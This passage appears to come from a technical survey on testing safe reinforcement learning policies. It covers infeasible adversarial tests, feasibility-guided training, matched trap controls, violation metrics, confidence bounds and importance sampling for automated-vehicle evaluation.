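Searches for failures are especially prone to producing impossible tests, because they reward the generator for collisions whether or not those collisions are avoidable. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes how making surrounding traffic as hostile as possible often leads to crashes that no driving policy could prevent. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, a 2026 study of adversarial training for driving, for example, the pre-trained generator frequently made a car in the next lane drive straight into the side of the vehicle under test. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios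 at Road Junctions* (2024) discarded 141 of 3,730 simulation runs because they contained unavoidable collisions.

The share can be much larger. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked whether a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided each generated collision. The model driver would have avoided 88.7% of the collisions from their own generator, about twice the share for the best outside generator they tested. It would therefore have failed to avoid more than half of the collisions from the other generators.

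Better generators produce fewer impossible tests. Chen and colleagues, for example, estimate the edge of the viable set from recorded driving and discourage the traffic from pushing the vehicle past it. But the estimate is learned, so a tester still has to check each test.

### Showing that a test can be passed

In an environment without randomness, one safe run proves that a test is feasible. Proving that a test is impossible takes an argument that covers every policy. Even a long search that finds no safe policy isn't enough, because a better policy might still succeed.

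**An analytic solution** can provide both kinds of proof. In the braking problem, nothing stops the vehicle sooner than full braking, so if full braking fails, every policy fails. Such a proof is rarely possible in real traffic. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a generator of test scenarios for self-driving software, classes a collision as avoidable if, at any instant, the car had at least 5 metres of room to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than $v^2/(2a) + 1.5$ metres. It fixes $a$ at 6.5 m/s² and calls the result "weak evidence" of a correctable fault. At 20 m/s, the formula gives 32.3 metres, but a vehicle on the wet road needs 50. Taken literally, the "at any instant" condition is also met if the road was clear several seconds before another car swerved into the lane.

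**A search for one safe run** needs only a simulator that can return to earlier states. In search-based testing, the reference trace is such a run, and it shows that a level can be completed. In a random environment, though, the search may succeed by luck. If every policy crashes from a given start 99% of the time, 100 attempts still have a 63% chance of including a safe run. The tester should rerun the policy that the search found, unchanged, with new random draws.

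A specialist policy trains on the doubtful environment itself. The environment still counts as held out as long as the policy under test, and the people tuning it, gain nothing from the specialist's training. Several different specialists are better than one because each reveals only part of the viable set, which is why Chen and colleagues collected driving data from several algorithms.

A human demonstration proves that a test is feasible if the person has the same view and controls as the policy. A failed demonstration is only weak evidence that the test is impossible, since people react slowly, and the same applies to models of human drivers. Xiao and colleagues repeated their check with two other reference models, which differ mainly in reaction delay and braking. The share of avoidable collisions was 79.7% with one and 97.1% with the other. Across all three models, 73.8% of the collisions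 were avoidable by every model and 97.8% by at least one. The 97.8% figure is the relevant one for feasibility, because one successful driver is enough. The remaining 2.2% may also be avoidable, because the models mainly brake and a policy could also steer.

### Solutions that use hidden information

A search algorithm can read the simulator's full state, but the policy under test sees only its own observations. Suppose the road forks, one branch is icy, and the policy can't see which. The search finds the safe branch every time. If each branch is icy half the time, the policy crashes in half of the tests whichever one it takes.

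Each of these tests is feasible on its own, because a policy that always goes left passes half of them and one that always goes right passes the rest. But no single policy passes them all. A tester who judged policies by the search results would expect no collisions and blame the best possible policy for failing half the tests.

The reference policy should therefore have the same observations as the policy under test. Training a second reference that sees the hidden parameter can also help. If this second reference passes a test that the best policy without the parameter fails, the agent probably needs a new sensor.

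Hidden brake strength causes less trouble in the braking tests, because braking at once is the safest response however strong the brakes are. A policy that always braked at once would earn very little reward, so hidden brake strength becomes a problem again if the test also requires progress.

### Feasibility-Guided Exploration

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) addresses the same problem in training. Its method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), trains a policy to be safe in as many conditions as possible without knowing in advance which conditions make safety possible.

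A parameter $\theta$ fixes the starting state, the dynamics and the states that count as unsafe. One of their examples is close to the braking problem: a car follows another, and $\theta$ sets its maximum acceleration and its initial relative speed. Training on the average over $\theta$ neglects rare conditions. Training on the worst $\theta$ fails if even one condition is impossible, such as a snowstorm at a speed where any car would lose its grip. Every policy then has the same worst-case score, and the agent gets no guidance on the conditions it could handle. So and colleagues therefore look for the largest set of conditions that can be made safe:

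$$\max_{\Theta' \subseteq \Theta} |\Theta'| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{some policy being safe for every } \theta \in \Theta' .$$

They call this the parameter-robust avoid problem with unknown feasibility.

#### Learning from one-sided evidence

FGE has to estimate which parameters $\theta$ are feasible. A safe run shows that $\theta$ is feasible, but a crash may only mean that the current policy is poor. FGE therefore stores every parameter on which any version of the policy has run safely. It trains a classifier on a mixture of these parameters, all labelled feasible, and parameters from recent runs, labelled by their outcome.

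Let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples that come from the store. Let $p_D(\theta)$ and $\rho(\theta)$ be how often $\theta$ occurs in the store and in the recent runs, and let $p^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the current policy's chance of surviving it. For a stored parameter, the ideal classifier's estimate is

$$\frac{\alpha\, p_D(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\, p^{\pi}(\theta)\,\rho(\theta)}{\alpha\, p_D(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\rho(\theta)} .$$

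Suppose the policy used to survive some $\theta$ but now always crashes there, and $\theta$ is equally common in both sources. With the default $\alpha = 0.5$, a classifier trained on both sources would estimate 0.5, which just meets the threshold for "feasible". A classifier trained only on recent runs would estimate 0. If $\theta$ were nine times as common in the recent runs, the classifier trained on both sources would estimate 0.1 and wrongly reject $\theta$.

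An impossible parameter never receives a positive label, so the ideal classifier gives it exactly 0. From this, So and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier never accepts an impossible parameter. A real neural network can still accept one, for instance by interpolating between two feasible cases. The ideal classifier also gives 0 to any feasible parameter that no policy has survived yet, so a low estimate doesn't show that a test is impossible.

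FGE uses the classifier to choose training episodes. In the experiments, 88% of new episodes used parameters that the classifier currently rejected, 10% reused feasible parameters on which the policy performed badly, and 2% drew parameters from the original distribution.

#### Experiments and coverage gain

So and colleagues compared FGE with eight other ways of choosing training conditions on five tasks: a toy game, a driving task, two simulated robots and an aircraft flying in formation. They also tested it against three of the eight on a lunar lander controlled from images. All the methods trained the policy with PPO.

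The true feasible set was unknown in most tasks, so a parameter counted as feasible if any method had survived it in any training run. The safety rate is the share of feasible parameters that a policy survives. A feasible parameter is hard if domain randomisation (training on parameters drawn uniformly at random) never survived it in any run, and coverage gain is the share of hard parameters that the new method survives. Coverage loss is the share of parameters that domain randomisation survived at least once and the new method does not.

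FGE had the highest safety rate overall and the largest coverage gain in every environment. According to So and colleagues, it achieved over 50% more coverage than the best existing method, measured only on challenging starting conditions.

Failed attempts are weak evidence that a test is impossible. In one hard case, a one-legged robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. Policies trained with VDS, a competing method, kept failing there, and a tester who had seen only those policies might have marked the gap as impossible. FGE eventually spent about a third of its samples on the gap and learned to survive it.

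FGE's safety rate was close to 100% in every environment, but its own successes helped define the feasible set, so it could have failed on many feasible parameters and still scored that high. Suppose 100 parameters are truly feasible, FGE survives 60 of them, and the other methods survive only some of those same 60. FGE then scores 100%. If a later method survived all 100, FGE's score would fall to 60%.

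#### What a test designer can use

The most useful idea for testing is to store every test that any policy has passed, together with the run that proves it, and to add to the collection as policies improve. A team can use the classifier to help choose where to look for more solutions, but shouldn't use it to decide which tests to delete.

FGE's choice of practice conditions is useful too. A specialist trained on a single very hard condition may fail because it needed to learn from easier ones first, as So and colleagues note. Training the reference policy across the whole range, with extra practice on unresolved tests, avoids some of these failures.

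The toy game shows how badly a raw failure count can mislead. In its base distribution, 90% of starts are easy, 9.99% are impossible and 0.01% are hard but feasible. A policy that mastered only the easy starts would fail about 1,000 of 10,000 tests, and on average only one of those failures would be avoidable.

Two assumptions limit how far the method transfers. It requires deterministic dynamics, so that one safe run is enough to show a parameter is feasible, and its formal definition lets the policy depend on $\theta$. A parameter that FGE counts as feasible might therefore not be feasible for an agent that can't observe it. The experiments also stopped after at most 1,000 steps, so surviving that long doesn't strictly prove safety for all time.

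### Matched controls in EnvTrap

A policy can fail a feasible test for reasons that have little to do with the danger, such as clumsiness or confusion at an unfamiliar scene. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EnvTrap*, separate these causes by building each robot test in three versions with the same objects. In one example, the robot has to clear a desk:

- In the **safe** scene, the robot can remove an object without harm.
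- In the **trap** scene, the same object supports a heavy one, which falls when the robot removes the support.
- In the **null-trap** scene, the heavy object stands beside the support, so the layout is just as unusual but the danger is gone.

Each set of scenes must pass three checks. The trap must stay stable for 30 seconds if the robot does nothing. The same actions must cause harm in the trap scene and complete the task safely in the other two. Five volunteers must agree that the layouts are plausible.

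Liu and colleagues tested five robot policies and two world models, which predict how a scene will change. These systems completed 80.0% to 95.7% of the safe scenes and caused harm in 78.6% to 92.9% of the trap scenes. They caused harm in only 0.0% to 1.4% of the null-trap scenes, so neither general clumsiness nor the unusual layouts can explain most of the failures. The systems did not come from safe reinforcement learning, but the test design would work equally well for policies that did.

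The low null-trap rate doesn't show that the systems understood the layout, because the second check guarantees that a robot can repeat its usual actions in the null-trap scene without causing harm. On average, about 86% of the systems' actions were identical in the safe and trap scenes.

For the vehicle, a null version of a test that starts 26 metres from an obstacle would put the same obstacle at that distance in the next lane. A policy that also crashed there would have a problem other than late braking.

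#### Is there a safe way through the trap?

The 30-second check shows that the robot can avoid harm for at least that long by standing still, but not that it can finish the task safely. The benchmark's rules require rearranged scenes to remain feasible, but none of the three checks tests this. In one category, the robot is told to put heat-sensitive plastic into a hot pan, and it isn't obvious how it could do this safely.

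Liu and colleagues did check for a safe path in two additional tasks, one with an object that falls when a drawer opens and one with an object in the path of a door. Three of the policies caused harm in 101 of 120 trap episodes (84.2%). This is the stronger evidence of avoidable failure, though it covers only two tasks.

In a separate study of 30 scenes, human volunteers judged correctly about 96% of the time whether the proposed action was dangerous. The necessary information was therefore visible in the image, and hidden information probably doesn't explain the failures. The volunteers did not operate the robot, so their answers don't prove that a safe run exists.

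### Reporting excess violations

The simplest correction is to run a reference policy on the same tests and subtract its violation rate. With $V(\pi)$ for the violation rate of the tested policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the best known policy with the same observations and actions,

$$\text{excess violations} = V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{ref}}) .$$

For the vehicle that brakes half a second late and can decelerate at 3 m/s², the reference is full braking without the delay. The excess over that reference is 25.8% minus 14.4%, or 11.4 points. This comparison also works in random environments, where even the best policy sometimes causes harm. The diabetes study would have needed such a reference for each patient.

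If a safer policy than the reference exists, the excess understates how many violations were avoidable. If the excess is negative, the tested policy should become the new reference. The report should also give the reference's reward, since a policy that never moves sets a safety standard that no useful policy can match.

Tests with neither a known safe run nor a proof of impossibility should be reported separately. Suppose that, out of 1,000 deterministic tests, 820 have a known safe run, 120 are provably impossible and 60 are unresolved. The tested policy fails 41 of the 820 and all of the others. Its failure rate on feasible tests is 5.0% if the unresolved tests are all impossible, and 11.5% if they are all feasible. Reporting both figures shows how much the failure rate depends on the unresolved tests, and finding safe runs for even a few of them would narrow the range.

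Evidence that a test is feasible has to come partly from outside the policy under test. If the tester counted a test as feasible only when this policy had passed it, the policy's failure rate on feasible tests would be zero by definition.

### Do impossible tests hide real danger?

One objection to removing the hardest tests is that it makes a dangerous system look safe. A pedestrian hit on an icy road is hurt whether or not a better policy could have stopped in time. Developers also have an incentive to label failed tests impossible too readily, because they benefit when those failures are excluded.

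The second concern is a good reason to require proof of impossibility and to call everything else unresolved. Impossible tests should still stay in the report, given the first concern, because they help show where and how to deploy the system. With brakes of 3 m/s² and obstacles at least 40 metres away, no policy can make 20 m/s safe, but a speed limit of 15 m/s would make every start survivable. If the operator can't impose such a limit or otherwise ensure more room to stop, the vehicle shouldn't drive on those roads.

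An impossible start may also result from an earlier mistake. At 20 m/s with brakes of 4 m/s², a vehicle 40 metres from an obstacle can't stop in time. Half a second earlier, it was 50 metres away, and full braking would have been just enough. If the obstacle was already visible then, the tester should move the start to before that point and test whether the policy avoids the impossible situation.

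## Measuring violations and their uncertainty

Excess violations are the difference between two estimated rates. Summarising the same episodes differently can reverse a comparison between two policies, and so can retraining the policies with new random seeds.

### Four summaries of the same costs

Suppose the budget is 25 and a tester runs two policies for ten episodes each, with these costs:

- **Policy A:** 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 30, 35, 40, 45, 50
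- **Policy B:** 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 150

| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | Total cost divided by number of episodes | 20 | 20 |
| Violation rate | Share of episodes that cost more than the budget $d$ | 50% | 10% |
| Catastrophe rate | Share that cost more than a multiple of the budget, here $4d$ | 0% | 10% |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) | Mean cost of the worst episodes, here the worst 20% | 47.5 | 80 |

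Policies A and B both meet the CMDP constraint. A exceeds the cost budget five times as often as B, but the cost of B's single violation is three times that of A's worst. B is safer if every violation does about the same damage, but A may be safer if damage grows with cost.

The catastrophe rate depends on the chosen multiple. Tetteh and Fleming used $4d$, but at $6d$ policy B would have no catastrophes at all, so the tester should fix the multiple before seeing any results. CVaR avoids this cliff edge. For the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes, it is

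$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{c}\Big\{\, c + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-c,\,0)\big] \Big\},$$

which also works when $\alpha$ times the number of episodes isn't a whole number. The drawback is that few episodes contribute to it. In a test of 50 episodes, the worst 5% amounts to two and a half episodes, so one unlucky run can change the result a lot.

Another measure, time to first violation, suits deployments that end at the first violation. If a tester stops ten runs at 10,000 steps and six have had no violation, averaging the times from the other four would leave out the six best runs. The tester can say only that the median time is above 10,000 steps.

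Averages can also hide a change over time. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) give a hypothetical example of three agents that have the same average reward while conditions steadily worsen, although the agent that starts highest ends lowest. They recommend plotting performance over time, which is just as useful for cost.

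### Comparing the whole cost distribution

A tester can also compare the full distribution of a policy's episode costs with an acceptable distribution. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method around this comparison, because a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still have rare episodes with very high costs.

They divide each episode's cost by the budget and cap the result at 1, so every violation has the value 1. The designer then specifies a reference distribution: the share of episodes that should have no cost, $a_0^*$, the share that may violate the budget, $a_1^*$, and how the remaining costs should spread out in between. If the policy's own shares are $a_0$ and $a_1$, the first part of the discrepancy is

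$$\max(a_0^* - a_0,\, 0) + \max(a_1 - a_1^*,\, 0).$$

A policy with fewer violations than the reference is therefore not penalised. The second part, a kernelised Stein discrepancy, measures how far the costs between zero and the budget depart from the reference. Adding a large enough multiple of the total discrepancy to the reference's risk gives an upper bound on the policy's risk. Training improves reward while an estimate of this bound stays below a limit, and otherwise only reduces cost.

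Because costs are capped, this check depends on how often a policy exceeds the budget, but not by how much. With a reference of 20% cost-free episodes and 5% violations, the first part of the discrepancy is 0.45 for policy A and 0.25 for policy B, because a cost of 150 counts the same as a cost of 30. Chemingui and colleagues intend this, since they treat all overruns as equally catastrophic. A tester who cares about the size of violations could cap costs at $4d$ instead.

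Chemingui and colleagues report that the method kept costs under control with only 8, 16 or 32 episodes per round of training. So few episodes may be enough to guide training, but they are far too few for a final test. A policy that violates its budget in 5% of episodes will show no violations in a batch of eight about two-thirds of the time.

### Why reward belongs beside every safety figure

Chemingui and colleagues also provide a good example of how misleading a violation rate can be without the reward. These are their results for PointGoal1, a robot navigation task, over the last fifth of training:

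| Method | Episodes within budget | Average reward in those episodes |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.21 |
| Sauté | 56.3% | 14.26 |
| Simmer | 85.8% | 12.33 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.77 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.68 |

SteinGate and EVO are tied on safety, but SteinGate earned 2.7 times as much reward, so it is clearly the better of the two on this task. Sauté and Simmer both earned more than SteinGate on this task and the similar CarGoal1 task, but broke the budget much more often. This contradicts the paper's claim that SteinGate consistently earned more than Sauté and Simmer.

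The reward column leaves out every episode that exceeded the budget, so CPO's 19.21 describes only about a quarter of its episodes. A held-out test should report reward over all episodes, and can report reward for safe episodes separately.

In the extreme case, a policy has a low cost only because it does little. Tetteh and Fleming ran 1,000 evaluation episodes on a simulated racing circuit, and no policy completed any of the route's seven stages. The policies with the lowest costs had mostly just driven less. Across six groups of policies, average cost had a correlation of 0.978 with distance travelled, although two of the groups account for much of this correlation.

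### What zero violations show

A policy with a true violation rate of $p$ gets through $n$ independent episodes without a violation with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

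If a policy stays within its budget in all $n$ test episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 episodes without a violation. A policy with no violations in 50 episodes could still have a violation rate of one in 20.

This is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson limit, which also covers tests with some violations. For example, one violation in 50 episodes gives an upper limit of 9.1%. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) prefer this limit in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* because its stated confidence holds for any sample size, whereas intervals based on the normal distribution can be too narrow for small samples. With zero violations, the usual normal interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the test proved the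 policy perfectly safe.

The formula requires independent episodes, and repeated episodes in the same environment aren't independent. Suppose a policy always crashes in 5% of layouts and never in the rest. If a tester runs 20 episodes in each of 50 layouts, there is a 7.7% chance that none of them is bad. The tester would then have 1,000 clean episodes and report an upper limit of 0.3%, when the true rate is 5%. The correct $n$ is 50, the number of layouts, which gives an upper limit of 5.8%. To use all 1,000 episodes in the formula, the tester would need to draw a new layout for each one.

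### Episodes, environments and training runs

Repeating episodes in one environment shows how much chance affects the outcome there. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) runs each of its driving test cases three times for this purpose. Testing in more environments shows how much the policy's safety varies between them. Retraining the policy with a new random seed shows how much the result depends on chance in training.

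Suppose a team trains $K$ policies with the same method and tests each one in the same $M$ environments, with $N$ episodes in each. If $\sigma^2$ stands for the variance from each source, and differences between environments affect all the policies alike, the variance of the average violation rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{KMN}.$$

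Running more episodes shrinks only the last term. With a single policy, $K$ is 1, so the first term stays at its full size however long the test runs.

For example, suppose half of a method's training runs produce policies with a violation rate of 2% and the other half produce policies with a rate of 12%, for an average of 7%. A team that trains one policy and tests it on 10,000 new environments will report about 2% or about 12%, with a margin of error well under one point. Either figure is accurate for that policy but five points from the method's average. Training ten policies and testing each on 100 new environments uses a tenth as many test episodes and estimates the method's average with a standard error of only 1.8 points.

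The number of environments and training runs needed depends on the claim. A company deploying one particular policy needs to test it in many environments, but can ignore the other policies it might have trained. Claiming that one training algorithm is safer than another requires many training runs. Anyone who plans to train a policy also needs to know what share of runs produced unsafe policies, because they'll get the result of a single run rather than the average.

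### Intervals over training seeds

To compare two methods, Tetteh and Fleming used a bootstrap over training runs, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the violation rate for each trained policy.
2. From each method's runs, draw the same number of runs at random, with repeats allowed.
3. Average each set and take the difference.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

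In the hardest driving setting tested, with ten runs per method, the image-based bonus reduced the catastrophe rate by 12.2 percentage points, with an interval from 3.2 to 21.8. Treating the 500 episodes per method as independent would have given an interval of about 7 to 17.5 points. The interval over runs is about 1.7 times as wide because episodes from the same policy tend to have similar results.

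Retraining with effectively the same settings changed the catastrophe rate by 7 to 8 points at each of the three difficulty levels, which justifies the extra width. Tetteh and Fleming therefore trust the direction of the improvement more than its size.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs. On the easiest setting, with three runs per method, the bonus increased the catastrophe rate by 18.7 points, with an interval from 5.3 to 35.3. The interval is probably too narrow, because three runs can form only ten different samples. A permutation test measures how often a random division of the six runs into two groups of three would give a difference at least as large. There are only 20 divisions, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05, even if every run of one method is worse than every run of the other. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that this test can't show that the increase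 is significant. Ten runs per method, the default in Fujimoto and colleagues' protocol, is a more sensible minimum.

An interval computed over training runs also leaves out some uncertainty about the environments. Every driving policy was tested on the same 50 scenarios, so the interval doesn't measure how much the result might change with a different 50. Resampling the scenarios as well as the runs would include that uncertainty.

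### From boundary tests to an overall risk

A boundary-critical failure rate becomes an estimate of overall risk once the tester knows how often ordinary operation gets that close to harm. Divide the small margins into bands, and write $w_b$ for the share of nominal episodes that enter band $b$ and $f_b$ for the failure rate after entering it. The overall violation rate is then

$$P(\text{violation}) = \sum_b w_b\, f_b .$$

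Suppose the vehicle's margin drops below 0.6 seconds in 0.1% of nominal episodes, usually because something appears suddenly in the road. Sorting these episodes by the margin at that moment might give:

| Margin on entry (seconds) | Share of nominal episodes | Failure rate | Violations per 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0.02% | 60% | 12 |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | 0.03% | 20% | 6 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.05% | 4% | 2 |
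| All three | 0.1% | 20% | 20 |

The overall risk is 0.1% times 20%, or 2 in 10,000. A nominal test would need about 15,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of including at least one such violation.

Boundary-critical tests reduce the number of episodes needed, but by less than it first appears, because evaluators still have to measure how often the vehicle enters the bands. In 10,000 nominal episodes it would enter about ten times. Combining that count with 200 boundary-critical tests gives an estimate with a relative standard error of about 35%. Nominal testing alone would need around 42,000 episodes to match this. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the entry count. Driving logs can improve this count without anyone being harmed, because a near miss also counts as an entry.

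To get the sum right, the tester must assign each episode to a single band, as the table does by using the margin on entry, because a vehicle may pass through the widest band on its way to the narrowest one. The tests also need the same mix of situations as the real entries. Equal numbers of tests in the three bands would give an average failure rate of 28% and make the estimated risk 40% too high. The sum also needs a term for violations that skip the bands, such as when an obstacle appears too close for any policy to avoid.

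### Weighting the tests

Importance sampling is a more general version of this calculation. The tester draws test cases from a distribution $q$ that favours dangerous situations, then weights each result by how common that case is in ordinary operation. With $p$ for the ordinary distribution and $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ test cases,

$$P(\text{violation}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\text{violation in test } i\}\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} .$$

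Suppose half of 1,000 tests start inside the vehicle's margin bands, which ordinary operation enters 0.1% of the time. Each of those tests has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 100 of them fail, they contribute 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, the same risk of 2 in 10,000.

The other 500 tests each have a weight of almost 2. A single failure among them would add 20 in 10,000 to the estimate, ten times the contribution of all the failures near the boundary. If the true failure rate in ordinary situations is one in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of these tests fails. The team would then report a risk of 2 in 10,000 when the true figure is 12 in 10,000. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but a single run can be far off. If $q$ excludes ordinary situations altogether, the estimate will miss these failures however many tests the team runs.

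The formula also relies on an accurate $p$. If the vehicle actually enters the bands in 0.5% of episodes instead of 0.1%, the risk is five times the estimate, and more boundary-critical tests won't correct this. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, for example, describes how a simulated roundabout with the wrong distribution of distances between vehicles can underestimate the crash rate and make an automated vehicle look safer than it is.

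Even an accurate entry frequency applies only to the policy that produced it. Suppose a cautious policy enters the bands in 0.1% of episodes and fails in 20% of those, while a hurried policy enters in 1% and fails in 5%. The hurried policy fails a quarter as often on boundary-critical tests, but its overall risk is higher, at 5 in 10,000 episodes compared with 2 in 10,000 for the cautious one. The tester therefore has to measure entry frequency separately for each policy, and again after retraining.

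### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

Road safety researchers have used importance sampling on a large scale because serious crashes are rare, a problem Liu and Feng (2024) call the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) set out the basic approach, which is to simulate ordinary traffic, make dangerous behaviour by other vehicles more frequent, and correct the accident rate with weights.

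In 2023, Feng and colleagues published a method in *Nature* for training the surrounding vehicles to create these dangerous moments. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing automated vehicles, the method removes long stretches of normal driving from the training data and keeps the moments that demand a reaction, such as another driver running a red light. A vehicle under test then meets rare events more often. Photographs published by Michigan Engineering (2023) show that the team also tested a real car on a track with simulated surroundings.

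This approach handles the dependence on the policy better than starting every test near the boundary. The test begins in ordinary traffic, and the vehicle's own driving helps determine whether it gets into danger. If $u_k$ is what the surrounding vehicles do at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the situation at that point, the weight for a whole test is

$$\prod_k \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)} .$$

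The tested policy's probabilities cancel out of this product because the policy responds to a given situation in the same way in both kinds of traffic. The ratio is 1 at any step where the surrounding vehicles behave normally, so changing their behaviour only at a few critical moments keeps the weights from varying widely. The tester still needs an accurate model of how people drive, because $p$ comes from it.

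The 2023 work is now part of a broader scheme. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two tests. The first presents known situations at several levels of risk and records whether the vehicle crashes. In Part II, this test covers 14 driving skills. The second uses importance sampling to estimate the crash rate in simulated traffic. It also measures how well the vehicle stays out of danger, for instance by not lingering in another driver's blind spot. It includes crashes between other vehicles, since a car that brakes hard to avoid a crash may cause a collision behind it.

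Liu, Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Vehicles spend most of their time in ordinary driving, so this doesn't mean that it is riskier per mile. It is still a strong reason to keep testing ordinary situations, where each failure carries a large weight.

### Bounds for environments not yet seen

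A violation rate averaged over all environments can hide a few in which the policy is very unsafe. High-confidence generalisation bounds address this by putting an upper limit on the share of new environments in which the policy will fall below a chosen standard. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents algorithms with such guarantees. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the paper's analysis assumes the tester knows the policy's exact performance in each sampled environment.

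Under that assumption, the simplest bound has the same form as the zero-violation limit, with environments in place of episodes. If all $n$ sampled environments meet the standard, then with confidence $1-\delta$, at least a fraction $\delta^{1/n}$ of new environments will meet it. For 200 environments and 99% confidence, that fraction is 97.7%.

In practice, the tester has to estimate performance from a limited number of episodes. Schnitzer and colleagues calculate a conservative bound on performance in each environment, then count how many of these bounds fall short of the required standard. Each bound has a small chance of being wrong, so the final guarantee allows for a few of them being wrong.

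One of their experiments used 200 environments with 1,000 episodes in each. If a policy completed all 200,000 episodes without a violation, their theorem with the same settings would guarantee, with 99% confidence, that at least about 93% of new environments have a violation rate below about 0.9%. That is a modest guarantee for so many episodes without a violation, because the policy could still be dangerous in one environment out of 15.

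A tester can compute these bounds without knowing how the policy works or what the distribution of environments looks like. The bounds are valid only if the tester draws the test environments independently from the same distribution as the future ones, and the team fixes the policy before the test. Environments found by searching for failures don't qualify, nor do environments the team used to choose between policies.

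A shifted family breaks the first requirement. If two distributions have a total variation distance of $\tau$, the share of substandard environments can be higher under the second by as much as $\tau$. If braking deceleration is 6 to 8 m/s² in training and 4 to 5 m/s² on wet roads, the ranges don't overlap, so the distance is 1 and every wet-road environment could be substandard. Schnitzer and colleagues leave to future work any guarantees that account for a measured shift. A tester can still draw a new sample of wet-road environments and calculate a bound from it, but that bound will apply only to wet roads drawn in the same way.

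## Reading the three results together

Four braking policies with the same nominal result show how much the other two families can add. Each drives the vehicle from the running example at 10 to 20 m/s. In the nominal tests, the obstacle is 40 to 80 metres away and the brakes can slow the vehicle at 6 to 8 m/s². The boundary-critical tests keep those speeds and brakes but leave only 0 to 2 metres to spare. The shifted tests keep the nominal speeds and distances but weaken the brakes to 4 m/s². The collision rates are calculated rather than sampled, so they need no confidence limits.

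| Policy | When it brakes | Nominal | Boundary-critical | Shifted | Average progress, nominal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Obstacle within 45 m | 0% | 0% | 10.9% | 32 m |
| B | Obstacle within $v^2/12 + 2$ m | 0% | 0% | 100% | 55 m |
| C | 0.3 seconds after the start | 0% | 100% | 6.4% | 21 m |
| D | At once | 0% | 0% | 2.6% | 17 m |

C comes closest to failing a nominal test. At 20 m/s it travels 6 metres before it brakes and up to 33.3 metres while it stops, so with the obstacle 40 metres away it has 0.7 metres left. In the boundary-critical tests, the delay uses up at least 3 metres, which is more than any start has to spare. With the weak brakes, C collides whenever $v^2/8 + 0.3v$ exceeds the starting distance. This can happen only above 16.7 m/s, and the overall rate is

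$$P_C = \frac{1}{10}\int_{16.7}^{20} \frac{v^2/8 + 0.3v - 40}{40}\, dv \approx 0.064 .$$

B needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop on the weak brakes but leaves only $v^2/12 + 2$, which is too little at any speed above 6.9 m/s. A's 45 metres are enough to stop from speeds up to 19.0 m/s. D's 2.6% is the share of starts that no policy could survive.

The obstacle is 60 metres away on average, so B uses most of the available road. D travels only its stopping distance, the minimum for any policy. B crashes in every shifted test, but a team that looked only at nominal safety and reward would choose it.

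### What each pattern suggests

B handles familiar brakes well, even with almost no room to spare, but fails completely when the brakes weaken. The nominal result rules out overfitting to the training environments, and D's result shows that 97.4% of the shifted tests were survivable. The most likely explanation is that B relies on brakes of at least 6 m/s². But if the tests also made the road look wet, the new appearance could have caused the failures instead. The tester can separate these explanations by running B with normal brakes on a wet-looking road and with weak brakes on a dry-looking one.

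If the collisions depend on braking strength, training a copy of B with braking strength as an input would show whether B collided only because it lacked that information.

The policy's own uncertainty is a poor substitute for these tests. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery zone, and existing safety filters let it collide. One filter relied on disagreement among several predictive models, but the disagreement stayed low even where all the predictions were wrong.

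**A** also passes the first two families, but its avoidable collisions on weak brakes all occur above 19.0 m/s. This suggests that its safety margin is too small at high speed. The collisions aren't enough to determine its braking rule, because a policy that brakes at $v^2/12 + 15$ metres would collide in exactly the same tests. With brakes of 3 m/s², however, A would collide in 36% of starts and the other policy in 66%.

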